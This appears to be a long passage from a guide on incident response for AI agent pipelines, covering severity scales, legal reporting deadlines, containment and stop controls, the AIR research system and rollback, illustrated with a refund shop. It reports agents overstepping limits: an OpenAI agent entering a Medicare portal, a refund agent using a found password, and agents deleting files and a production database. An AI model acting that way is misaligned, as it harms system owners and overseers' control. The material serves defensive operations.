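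| | Microsoft training unit | Microsoft toolkit | OWASP guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | P1: checkout blocked, logins failing or data lost; response in under 5 minutes | P0: an agent has harmed or is harming people or systems; under 1 hour | 4 (critical) in any category |
| Second level | P2: service degraded, or over 10% of outputs wrong; under 30 minutes | P1: an agent bypassed a policy and could cause harm; under 4 hours | Highest score is 3 |
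| Third level | P3: one agent slow or less accurate; next business day | P2: unusual behaviour without confirmed harm; under 24 hours | Highest score is 2 |
| Lowest level | P4: early warning signs; business hours | P3: faulty configuration, no effect on users; under 1 week | 1 (low) in every category |
| Main omissions | Permission, effects on other organisations | Size of the harm, whether staff can undo it | Permission, whether agents are still acting, response times |

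The toolkit is the only one of the three that makes permission central, but it sets no minimum size for incidents at its top level, P0. One example it gives is an unauthorised financial transaction. If a wrongly approved refund counts as unauthorised, the shop has about 18 P0 incidents on an ordinary day, and Microsoft would have the shop shut down the agent and notify its lawyers within an hour for each one. If the refund doesn't count, because the agent was allowed to pay refunds, staff could treat a fall in reliability at step 3 as unusual behaviour and take up to a day to respond.

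Both Microsoft scales also fix their response times without regard to how fast a pipeline works. If every refund is wrong, the toolkit's four hours for a P1 incident are long enough for 167 wrong payments, or about $10,000. An operator can calculate its own limit:

longest acceptable delay = acceptable loss / (runs per hour × share of runs affected × loss per affected run)

If the shop is willing to lose $500 before responding, it has 12 minutes to respond when every refund is wrong and two hours when one in ten is. The fall in step 3 adds failures in about 4% of runs, so the shop has nearly five hours.

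OWASP grades an incident by its highest score, so low scores in other categories can't offset a serious problem. A permanent deletion that scored 4 for data and 1 in every other category would average only 1.6. But a single mistaken score can raise the grade. If an officer overrates each of six independent factors 5% of the time, 26% of minor incidents will get too high a grade. This is tolerable if staff can easily lower a grade.

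The triage factors in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework include severity, the range of systems affected, the effect on customers or patients, and regulatory exposure, which the other scales largely leave out. An incident that is small in every other respect can still create a legal duty, so the organization should record that duty separately from the severity grade.

### A worked scale for the refund pipeline

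The scale below covers the first five of the duty officer's questions. The response times for severities 2 and 3 come from the $500 limit.

| Question | Severity 4 | Severity 3 | Severity 2 | Severity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the effects | Nothing to undo | A routine correction settles it | Only partly possible, or depends on another organisation | Impossible, and people rely on what was lost |
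| Agents still acting | Fault has ended | Fault recurs in up to 10% of runs | Fault recurs in more than 10% of runs | Staff can't find or stop the agents |
| Spread | One run | Several runs of one pipeline | Shared memory or other pipelines | Not used alone |
| Outside parties | None | Customers with wrong amounts or messages | Another organisation's system, or personal data sent to the wrong person | Serious harm to a person, or a loss the shop can't absorb |
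| Permission | Respected | Attempt to exceed it, blocked | Used a system, record or credential outside the task | Also disabled a safeguard or kept its access |
| Response begins | Next working day | Within 2 hours | Within 10 minutes | At once, with all affected agents stopped |

The most serious of the five answers sets the grade. If the fault went unseen for more than a week, the officer raises the grade by only one level, because a harmless spelling mistake doesn't become critical with age. If an answer is uncertain, the officer picks the higher of the plausible levels, as Microsoft also advises in its training unit. The incident commander reviews the grade whenever the facts change and can lower it with a written reason.

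Suppose the audit at step 3 reveals the fall in reliability at the end of the second day. By then the change has caused about 83 extra failed runs, and the final check has flagged all but eight of them. Staff can correct the refunds by their normal procedure. The fault recurs in about 5% of runs and affects only one pipeline and its customers, and the agent has stayed within its permission. On these facts, the incident is severity 3. If the same change goes unnoticed for ten days, it causes about 417 extra failures, and the incident moves up one level for time, to severity 2.

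In the second case, the shop has told a different agent to remove duplicate entries from its store credit records. The agent deletes 3,000 customers' balances, and the shop finds that it never set up a backup for that table. The run finished in seconds, no agent is still acting, and the website works normally. The incident is still severity 1 because the shop owes customers money and no longer knows how much. It also falls at the highest level of both Microsoft scales, as lost customer data on one and harm to a system on the other. With no agent to stop, the urgent work is to protect whatever could help reconstruct the balances, such as old emails and payment records.

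In the third case, a refund agent can't load an order because the order service is slow. It searches old support tickets, finds a warehouse manager's password in one of them, logs in to the warehouse system and reads the packing list. It then pays the correct refund. The agent changed nothing in the warehouse system and the customer is satisfied, but this is severity 2 on the worked scale because the agent used a credential and a system outside its task.

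| Case | Outage scale | Microsoft training unit | Microsoft toolkit | Worked scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 falls to 93%, found after two days | Lowest or none | P3 | P0 or P2 | Severity 3 |
| Store credit deleted, no backup | Lowest or none | P1 | P0 | Severity 1 |
| Manager's password used, nothing changed | None | No matching level | P1 or P2 | Severity 2 |

### Whether a harmless trespass deserves a high grade

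Many engineers would object to waking people over the borrowed password. The agent caused no loss, and the real fault was arguably that someone put a password in a support ticket. If staff respond to every such event within ten minutes, they'll have less attention for incidents that cost customers money. They may also stop reporting odd behaviour if each report sets off an emergency response. The Microsoft toolkit's examples give this view some support, since they list unexpected tool calls under P2, which allows a day to respond.

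However, a run that did no damage is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. The agent read a packing list because it needed one, but the same login might have let it change stock records or prices. A slow order service affects many requests at once, so other runs may already have found the same password. If an agent can get around a permission, the shop's other estimates of harm also become less reliable, because they assume that its agents use only the systems on their list.

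The decision depends mainly on the chance of a damaging repeat before the next working day. If the faster response costs an extra $1,000 in staff time and misuse of the warehouse system could cost $200,000, the faster response pays for itself if it removes a risk of at least 0.5%. No published figures give the real probability. The intrusion at Hugging Face came two weeks after the decision on 27 June not to stop OpenAI's evaluation. That is a warning, but it's a single case that became known because it ended badly, and nobody publishes reports on the odd actions that led to nothing.

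The shop can limit the burden of a high grade by keeping it brief. Staff revoke the password, remove it from the ticket and search the other trajectories for logins outside the permitted list. A second case would show that the high grade was right. If they find none, the commander lowers the grade to severity 4 and the team can study the agent's behaviour during working hours.

### The Medicare portal case

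An intrusion into an Australian government system in June 2026 did little technical damage as far as is known, and much of the criticism that followed was about how long OpenAI took to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme.

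The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
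| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

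Nobody at either organisation is known to have noticed the intrusion during the first 55 days. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed older runs after the Hugging Face incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On the worked scale, this is severity 2 because the agent used another organisation's system, and the time it went unnoticed raises it to severity 1.

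OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days before notifying the agencies. It wanted to finish its investigation and then give them a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's own account and press reports. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay was also a security risk, because the vulnerability was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, and anyone else who found it before then could have used it. OpenAI had not waited like this before informing Hugging Face.

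OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The agency caused some of this delay, but a sender can reduce it by telephoning and asking for an acknowledgement.

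A protocol can prevent a similar delay by setting a deadline for the first notice. A reasonable deadline for the shop is 24 hours after staff conclude that its agents have probably affected another organisation's system. The notice should identify the system, the time of the activity (with its time zone), what the agent did, what staff don't yet know, and a person to call. It doesn't need to give a root cause. The shop should keep a security contact for every organisation its pipeline normally deals with. If an agent exceeds its permission and reaches an organisation that isn't on the list, the national cybersecurity agency can often help find the right person.

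Someone must also have the authority to send the notice. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, communications staff carry out external communication, the legal and compliance team is accountable for it, and the incident commander is consulted. If the shop's lawyers are accountable, they also need a rota that covers nights and weekends, or the 24 hours may pass before anyone can approve the notice.

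### Legal duties and deadlines

The law most likely to affect an ordinary operator in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rework's *AI Incident Response Playbook*, a vendor's guide, notes that Article 33 of the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach. The period begins when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, even if its investigation has barely started. Refunding the wrong amount is not a data breach, but it probably is one if step 9 emails a customer's name, address and purchases to another customer. The organisation does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

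*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Providers are the organisations that develop such systems or market them under their own name. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days if a person has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

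Under Article 73, the 15 days can also start when a deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so a company that runs someone else's high-risk agent should inform the provider immediately. The provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who rewrites a prompt to test a theory could break this rule without realising it.

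The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules that define high-risk systems and set out their obligations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems in the first group already on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, with a separate deadline in 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

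The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The reporting duty may therefore already apply, even though the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template before the postponement, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the final guidance has yet to appear. A provider that has a serious incident before December 2027 should ask a lawyer instead of assuming that it has no duty. The duty is unlikely to cover the refund pipeline, because paying refunds is not among the high-risk uses, but it could cover an agent that screened the shop's job applicants.

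Two American state laws require developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. A shop that buys access to a model and builds a refund agent on it would not normally have to report under either law.

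| Law | Whom it binds | Longest time to report | Applies to the refund pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours | Yes, if personal data leaks |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, with shorter limits of 10 and 2 days | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
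| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | No |

Most operators of agent pipelines therefore have no duty to report an incident merely because an AI agent caused it. Their reporting duties come from laws on data, security and particular industries. For the EU, the Coalition for Secure AI lists NIS2 for critical infrastructure and DORA for financial institutions. For the United States, it lists CIRCIA for critical infrastructure, HIPAA for health data and the breach laws of all 50 states. Contracts, especially those with banks and payment companies, can add shorter reporting deadlines.

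Staff can't work through these laws during an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend spending part of the first 30 days of a response programme on a preliminary list of the laws that may apply to each AI system. The shop's version could be a single page that a lawyer checks every few months. Copying the legal section of a published template is risky. The Microsoft toolkit cites Article 62 instead of Article 73 for the EU duty and gives only the 15-day limit, so an operator of critical infrastructure relying on it could miss the two-day deadline. The toolkit also reserves notices to regulators for P0 incidents, but the shop should check for legal duties at every severity, because a single misdirected email can start the 72-hour period.

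## Stopping the agents and containing their effects

Responders need to contain a serious incident within minutes, usually before anyone knows the cause. An engineer can often contain a fault on an ordinary server by taking the machine off the network. The refund agents are harder to contain because several of them may have valid logins, unfinished work and messages from one another. Responders have to revoke the logins, halt the work and block the messages in an order that stops the worst harm first and keeps the evidence.

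### The order of actions

| Order | Action | At the shop | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block outward actions | The harness holds every payment, store credit and email | These effects are the hardest to undo, and one setting can hold them all |
| 2 | Revoke credentials | Staff cancel the agents' logins at the bank, the email service and the databases | An agent may reach a service without going through the harness |
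| 3 | Halt queued and scheduled work | Staff pause new requests, retries and timed jobs | New runs could start with new credentials |
| 4 | Stop sub-agents | Staff end every agent process still running | Sub-agents may continue with tasks they have already received |
| 5 | Freeze shared memory and files | Staff block changes to them and stop other pipelines from reading suspect entries | Stored errors can spread to later runs, and late changes can destroy evidence |
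| 6 | Preserve logs and state | Staff copy them before anyone restarts a process | A restart can erase whatever exists only in working memory |

The first block should cut off all tools that act outside the pipeline at once, including the one that issues store credit. The harness should also pause the run rather than return an error, because the agent would treat the error as a new observation and plan around it.

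AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an unofficial draft playbook for small teams, recommends revoking the agent's credentials at each service, rather than shutting the agent down, as soon as staff have judged whether the harm is still growing. An agent without credentials can do little, and leaving it running lets investigators examine its process and working memory. The shop should still change the setting in its harness first, because that is faster than logging in to several services.

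Revocation can also fail without anyone noticing. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep relying on an outdated approval. Responders should therefore try a harmless request with the revoked credential and confirm that the service refuses it. They should do the same for credentials that agents passed on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical design in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. An operator shouldn't assume that its own services work this way.

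A new run can restore access that responders have revoked. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, issues fresh credentials when someone restarts an agent's isolated environment. This is good practice in normal operation, but an automatic restart during an incident could give the agent its access back. OpenAI's responders revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected service on 5–6 July, but agents had internet access again within days.

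The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment, which seems to contradict preserving evidence last. But at the shop, ten minutes of copying would let about seven more payments go out, and the first two actions destroy little evidence, so they need not wait. The coalition's advice is more important for measures that do destroy evidence, such as resetting an agent's memory or ending its process. Responders should copy the affected state before taking those.

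The harness can reduce the conflict by continuously sending logs to storage that the agents can't change. Responders then need to copy only what isn't in the logs, such as the queue and each agent's working memory. agent-axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, an unofficial handbook, lists other items to save in the first minutes, including approval decisions, memory entries that agents read or changed, and network connections that agents actually used.

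### Why ending one process is not enough

Suppose separate agents carry out steps 7 and 8 of the refund pipeline. An engineer ends the first agent's process a second after it sends a payment instruction. The second agent already has the instruction and its own access token, so it pays the customer. The harness may also treat the ended process as a crash, restart step 7 and send the same instruction again.

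*Airlock* (2026) compares the stopping controls in several kits and protocols for building agent systems. Three of them show why a stop command may not take effect immediately.

| Software | What an operator can cancel | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol through which agents exchange tasks | One task at a time | The task, because cancellation may fail |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, immediately or after the current turn | A tool call in synchronous code, which the cancellation doesn't interrupt |
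| Microsoft's Semantic Kernel | A group of cooperating agents (an experimental feature), or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received messages, and the message in progress |

Most of these controls depend on the running software to respond. Only ending a process forces a stop, and it stops only that process. Responders therefore need to check the receiving services for late calls once all agents appear to have stopped. The built-in controls in *Airlock* also don't identify which agents used a bad output, so the shop must determine that from its own records.

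The shop also needs to know which agents are running. An agent may create sub-agents or delegate a task through several others without the operator seeing it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators keep a registry of authorised agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. During an incident, the shop should halt the queue before making that comparison, because new agents may otherwise appear while staff are checking the list.

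Even a complete registry may miss communication channels that agents create themselves. The containment in *Airlock* covers messages that pass through its gateway and local control programs, so it might not cover an improvised message board like the one OpenAI's agents used.

The stop command also needs protection. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a case where a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The paper concludes that a reliable stop must use controls the agent can't alter, and that the system must verify who issues the command. At the shop, the stop button should require a staff login and act on the harness, rather than send the agent a message asking it to stop.

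### Choosing how much to stop

Stopping the whole pipeline is the safest choice when staff don't know how far the incident extends, but narrower options keep some of the service running.

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Works without a diagnosis and limits unknown side effects | Delays about 42 refunds an hour and may interrupt transactions |
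| Stop one step | Keeps the rest of the work moving | May leave the fault active if staff choose the wrong step |
| Drop to read-only | Lets agents look up orders and answer questions without changing records | Doesn't prevent agents from reading confidential data or passing on wrong information |
| Require human approval | Keeps payments moving, with a person checking each one | Takes staff time, and a reviewer may approve a plausible mistake |

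If the shop stops only one step, step 8 is usually the best choice. Holding payments there keeps errors in any of the seven earlier steps from leading to wrong payments, even when nobody knows which step caused them. After two hours, about 84 refunds would be waiting, a delay most customers would tolerate. Stopping step 3 makes sense once staff have traced the fault to it, but they still need to check the refunds that have already passed that step.

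Read-only access suits an agent that makes mistakes within its permissions, but it works poorly for the agent that used a warehouse manager's password, because reading the warehouse system was itself the violation. A read-only mode must also block writes to shared memory, a step agent-axiom's handbook lists as a separate containment option.

If a person had to approve every refund, 42 refunds an hour at three minutes each would occupy more than two people continuously. If the known fault concerns the 30-day return limit, ordinary code can send only returns made after 30 days to a person and let the others continue. Reviewers, like any second check, need the original order and policy.

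The severity grade helps staff decide how much to stop. For a severity 3 incident such as the fall in step 3, requiring approval for late returns may be enough. For the borrowed password, the shop should hold all outward actions until it has revoked the login and searched for other uses of it. If the shop can't tell which case it faces, it should start with the wider stop and narrow it as it learns more.

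Someone must have authority to make this choice. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample roles make the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer responsible for doing it, with the legal team consulted. The shop should make an exception and let any on-call employee hold payments without consulting anyone, because a hold is easy to reverse and a payment made during the consultation may not be.

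### A refund stopped between payment and ledger entry

An abrupt stop can create new errors. If each run takes five minutes and its steps are equally long, three or four refunds are in progress at any moment, and about one of them is at step 8 or later.

Suppose the agent has refunded a customer $80, and staff stop the run before it updates the ledger. Someone later restarts all unfinished runs from the beginning. Step 5 searches the ledger for an earlier refund, finds none, and allows a second $80 refund. Stopping the run has led to a duplicate payment, even though the first may have been correct.

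The harness can avoid this by treating runs differently according to where they are:

| Position of the run | Safe way to stop it |
|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 7 | Stop immediately, since nothing outside the pipeline has changed |
| Step 8, with no reply from the bank | Mark the payment as unknown, lock the order and ask the bank before any retry |
| After step 8 but before the ledger entry | Lock the order, hold the email and let ordinary code enter the payment from the bank's record |
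| After step 10 | Leave the records unchanged and add the run to the list for review |

The program that updates the ledger should record the payment even if the refund was wrong, because the money has moved. This keeps the accounts complete without involving the agent in the remaining work. If the fault may affect the ledger or the program, staff should stop the program too and put the payment on a separate list. The lock on the order still prevents a second refund while someone compares the records.

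In other businesses, an unfinished task may be more dangerous than a delayed one. An agent that manages a physical process, for example, may need to bring the equipment to a safe state before it stops. *Law at the Speed of AI*, citing Kolt, notes that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting can cause significant economic loss. Operators should decide beforehand where each task can stop safely, because a person responding to an alarm won't have time to work it out.

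### Containment that must already be in place

Sometimes an agent does all its damage before a person can respond. In September 2026 a software developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 of his working files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, an average of roughly 470 files per second. If the developer had stopped the agent after ten seconds, he would still have lost about 4,700 files at that rate.

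He had asked the agent to make 11 repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to test the repairs on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to clear and rebuild a test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files. The agent followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were part of the intended cleanup.

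The deletion also damaged the local repository of Git, the program that kept earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files' contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a version history stored in the same place as the files does not replace a separate backup.

The press accounts all rely on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar describes the deletion as alleged, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and other reports describe faster losses. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that an agent deleted the production database and volume-level backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds with a single call to its hosting provider.

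In the file deletion, the instruction to protect the originals failed, but an account with permission to change only the test folder's own files would have protected them. If the agent needed wider access, the system could have required approval for any command that deleted more than, say, 100 files. The developer would have had to approve the legitimate cleanup of 7,300 files, but he would also have had a chance to see that the command was about to remove seven times as many.

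The refund pipeline needs similar limits on payments. A normal hour has about 42 refunds, so the shop might hold any payments after the 65th in an hour. If a faulty loop made one $60 payment every second, this limit would reduce the loss over an hour from $216,000 to $3,900. The limit would not catch wrong refunds made at the normal pace, so the shop still needs audits.

Short-lived credentials also limit what a runaway agent can do. If an agent's access to the bank expires every ten minutes unless the harness renews it, responders can stop the renewals, and any agent they overlooked soon loses its access. At the normal pace, about seven payments could go out before the credential expires.

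### Automatic response with AIR

Fixed limits can stop an action that is too large or too frequent, but they don't recognise that a payment of normal size went to the wrong customer. AIR, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to recognise such problems from their meaning. Each of its rules has three parts:

- The trigger names a tool. AIR evaluates the rule only after the agent has used that tool.
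- The check describes an incident in ordinary language, and the agent decides whether the description fits the current environment and recent events.
- The remedy tells the agent how to contain the problem and restore a safe state.

One of the paper's example rules applies when an agent uses a tool that runs Python code. The rule checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others. A comparable rule for the shop could apply when the agent uses the payment tool, check whether the return was outside the policy limit, and, if so, hold any other payment on the order.

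After the remedy, the agent writes the rule that blocks similar plans in later runs, a stage that Xiao and colleagues call eradication.

The tests used three agents, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. The researchers wrote the original rules themselves from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. Some risky tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or couldn't carry them out, and the researchers excluded those tasks from the later measurements. The percentages here are shares of actual incidents, added up from the published results.

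| Agent | Incidents / risky tasks | Detected | Remedied | Effective rule against recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 / 750 | 96% | 100% of the 122 where a remedy applied | 94% |
| Household | 143 / 250 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Browser | 47 / 210 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

These results are strong, but AIR's detection rate was lower for some mistakes that are more like the shoe refund than a deleted file is. It detected 22 of 30 cases of biased code and 19 of 30 cases of code that didn't handle unexpected input. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low figures to tasks in which the agent didn't produce the fault, although they had counted all 30 tasks in each group as incidents.

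The table has no remediation figure for 18 of the 25 categories of coding risk, because the harm was irreversible. AIR checks only after the tool has finished, so it can't interrupt a single command that deletes thousands of files, and a rule triggered by the shop's payment tool would run after the money had left. AIR's best chance to prevent such harm is in later runs, through the new rule.

The researchers measured that effect by running the same sample of tasks three times. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. These results show that the new rules prevent repeat incidents well, but they are weaker evidence about tasks the system has never seen.

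AIR produced no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in the simulated household and 35 in the browser. But the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so the test is weak evidence about normal browser work from start to finish. The code agent had no false-alarm test. Even if the 85 tasks were typical of refunds, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, or 35 false alarms a day at the shop.

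The checks also made safe tasks take longer, on average 1.44 times as long for the household agent and 1.40 times as long for the browser agent. When an incident occurred, the check took 7 to 12 seconds on average and the remedy another 11 to 26 seconds. That is far quicker than calling an engineer, but other agents could keep acting in the meantime.

Detection also depends on the quality of the rules. When GPT-5 wrote them, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but would miss other dangerous objects. Others prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check and correct generated rules.

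When the agent had to find its own remedy instead of following a written one, successful repairs fell from 98% to 77% in the browser and, in a separate comparison, from 92% to 81% for the household agent. An operator should therefore write the repair procedure before an incident, even if an agent will carry it out.

### When the agent judges its own mistake

AIR's main weakness is that the agent that caused an incident also decides whether one has happened and carries out the repair. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the refund limit is 60 days might refund shoes returned too late, after 45 days, then check the return against the same wrong limit and find no incident. Agents in the failed runs from the Villanova study likewise seldom acted on evidence that they were wrong.

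Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, especially in complex tasks. They propose that the agent report its confidence and that AIR send uncertain cases to a person or an additional check. They haven't tested this proposal. It would help when the agent reports low confidence in a difficult case, but an agent that treats the 60-day limit as fact may report high confidence.

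The shop could reduce the problem by having separate code or another model do the check using the original documents. The harness should also send a random sample of high-confidence cases to people, who would never review those cases if it escalated only low-confidence ones.

AIR also conflicts with the containment sequence in practice, because it makes repairs through the agent's tools, which the agent can't use once staff have revoked its credentials. The shop should allow AIR-style repairs only for small mistakes within the agent's permissions. If an agent has used a forbidden system, staff should remove its access and make any repairs from separate accounts.

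### What to automate

The case for automatic response is strongest when an action is fast and its harm is permanent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that some automated overseers may need authority to stop agents because such overseers can react faster than people. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after it behaves unexpectedly. NVIDIA claims that its Sentry hardware design, which monitors agents from outside the machine they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

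People are slower than automatic systems, but they can recognise that two odd events are related or that stopping a task would cause more harm than letting it finish, and they can question whether the alarm is wrong. An automatic system that stops a refund after the payment has been made may leave the ledger incomplete, and a customer who learns what triggers the system could use it to block other people's refunds.

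The shop can divide the work between software and staff according to how easily it can reverse each response. Software should hold payments, pause the queue and reduce permissions without waiting for approval. If each false alarm holds one refund and an employee needs three minutes to release it, 35 false alarms a day would take 105 minutes of work. A person should decide whether to erase memory, reverse payments or end a transaction halfway through, unless waiting would clearly cause greater harm.

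An automatic hold also needs an owner and a deadline. The harness should phone the on-call employee immediately and try someone else after ten minutes without a reply. If nobody answers, the hold should stay in place, even though about 42 more refunds will queue up each hour.

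## Rolling back state and undoing outside effects

Once the agents have stopped and payments are on hold, staff can repair what the agents changed. On an ordinary server, this mostly means reinstalling a known version and loading a clean backup. A refund run also changes the agent's notes, the shop's accounts and a customer's bank balance, and no single backup contains all three.

### Four things that may need restoring

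| What changed | How staff restore it | What this leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Code, prompt or model version | Deploy the earlier version | Everything the faulty version has already done |
| The agent's memory and plan | Load a checkpoint or remove the wrong entry | Records and payments outside the agent |
| The organisation's data | Load a backup or correct single entries | Decisions that later runs based on the wrong data |
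| Effects in systems that others own | Take a new action that offsets the effect, or ask the owner to reverse it | Whatever people have done in the meantime |

Ordinary IT practice covers the first row well, as long as the harness recorded which versions each run used. A team that uses a vendor's model should also find out in advance how long the vendor will keep offering the earlier version.

Restoring a full database backup often undoes too much for the third row. Suppose 16 ledger entries are wrong and the fault began ten days ago. Returning the ledger to its state before the fault would also erase ten days of correct entries from a pipeline that handles 1,000 runs a day. It is safer to load the backup next to the live database and copy over only what is needed. A full restore suits cases like the deleted store credit balances, where a whole table is gone, if a backup exists.

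### Sorting actions before deployment

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a test of how agents recover from faults, divide the effects of tools into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An operator can apply the same division to everything its agents are able to do:

- An action is restorable if staff can put the earlier state back themselves.
- It is compensable if nobody can erase the effect, but a new action can offset it.
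- It is irreversible if neither is possible.

| Action | Class | How to repair it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the agent's memory | Restorable | Bring back the previous version | Later runs may have read the entry |
| Update the ledger | Restorable | Add a correcting entry from the bank's record | Later runs may have relied on it |
| Issue store credit | Compensable | Cancel the credit | The customer may have spent it |
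| Pay a customer | Compensable | Pay the difference, or ask for the excess back | The customer may refuse or be unable to pay |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Send a correction | The customer may already have acted on the first message |
| Delete a table that has no backup | Irreversible | Reconstruct what other records allow | Some of it is lost |

An email belongs in the last class because the shop can't recall it, even though a correction usually resolves the problem well enough for a low severity grade. The classes also help the shop decide which actions to hold until it has checked them.

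The inventory should start from the agent's credentials, because the agent can use every function they allow, including ones nobody intended it to use. For each function, the shop should record the undo action, the details it requires (such as the bank's payment reference), the deadline, the person who may carry it out and the date of the last test. The shop should treat an untested undo procedure as missing.

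An action with no known undo should count as irreversible, as in severity grading. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that looks for the action that reverses each tool call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If the system finds none, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. This would be dangerous for the shop, because the tool that sends email has no undo action.

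### The PocketOS deletion

The class of an action can also depend on the interface used to carry it out, as PocketOS discovered in April 2026 when its agent deleted its production database. Abdelwahab describes the case in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company blog of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to send a volumeDelete request for the storage volume that held the production data. The token was valid for everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Railway's API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a deployment script.

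Railway's API deleted the volume at once with no way to undo it, whereas a person deleting it through the dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision. The command also deleted dependent records, so the backups no longer appeared in the dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable, although HotHardware reported that the agent had deleted them too. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and it recovered all the data. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the deletion of backups.

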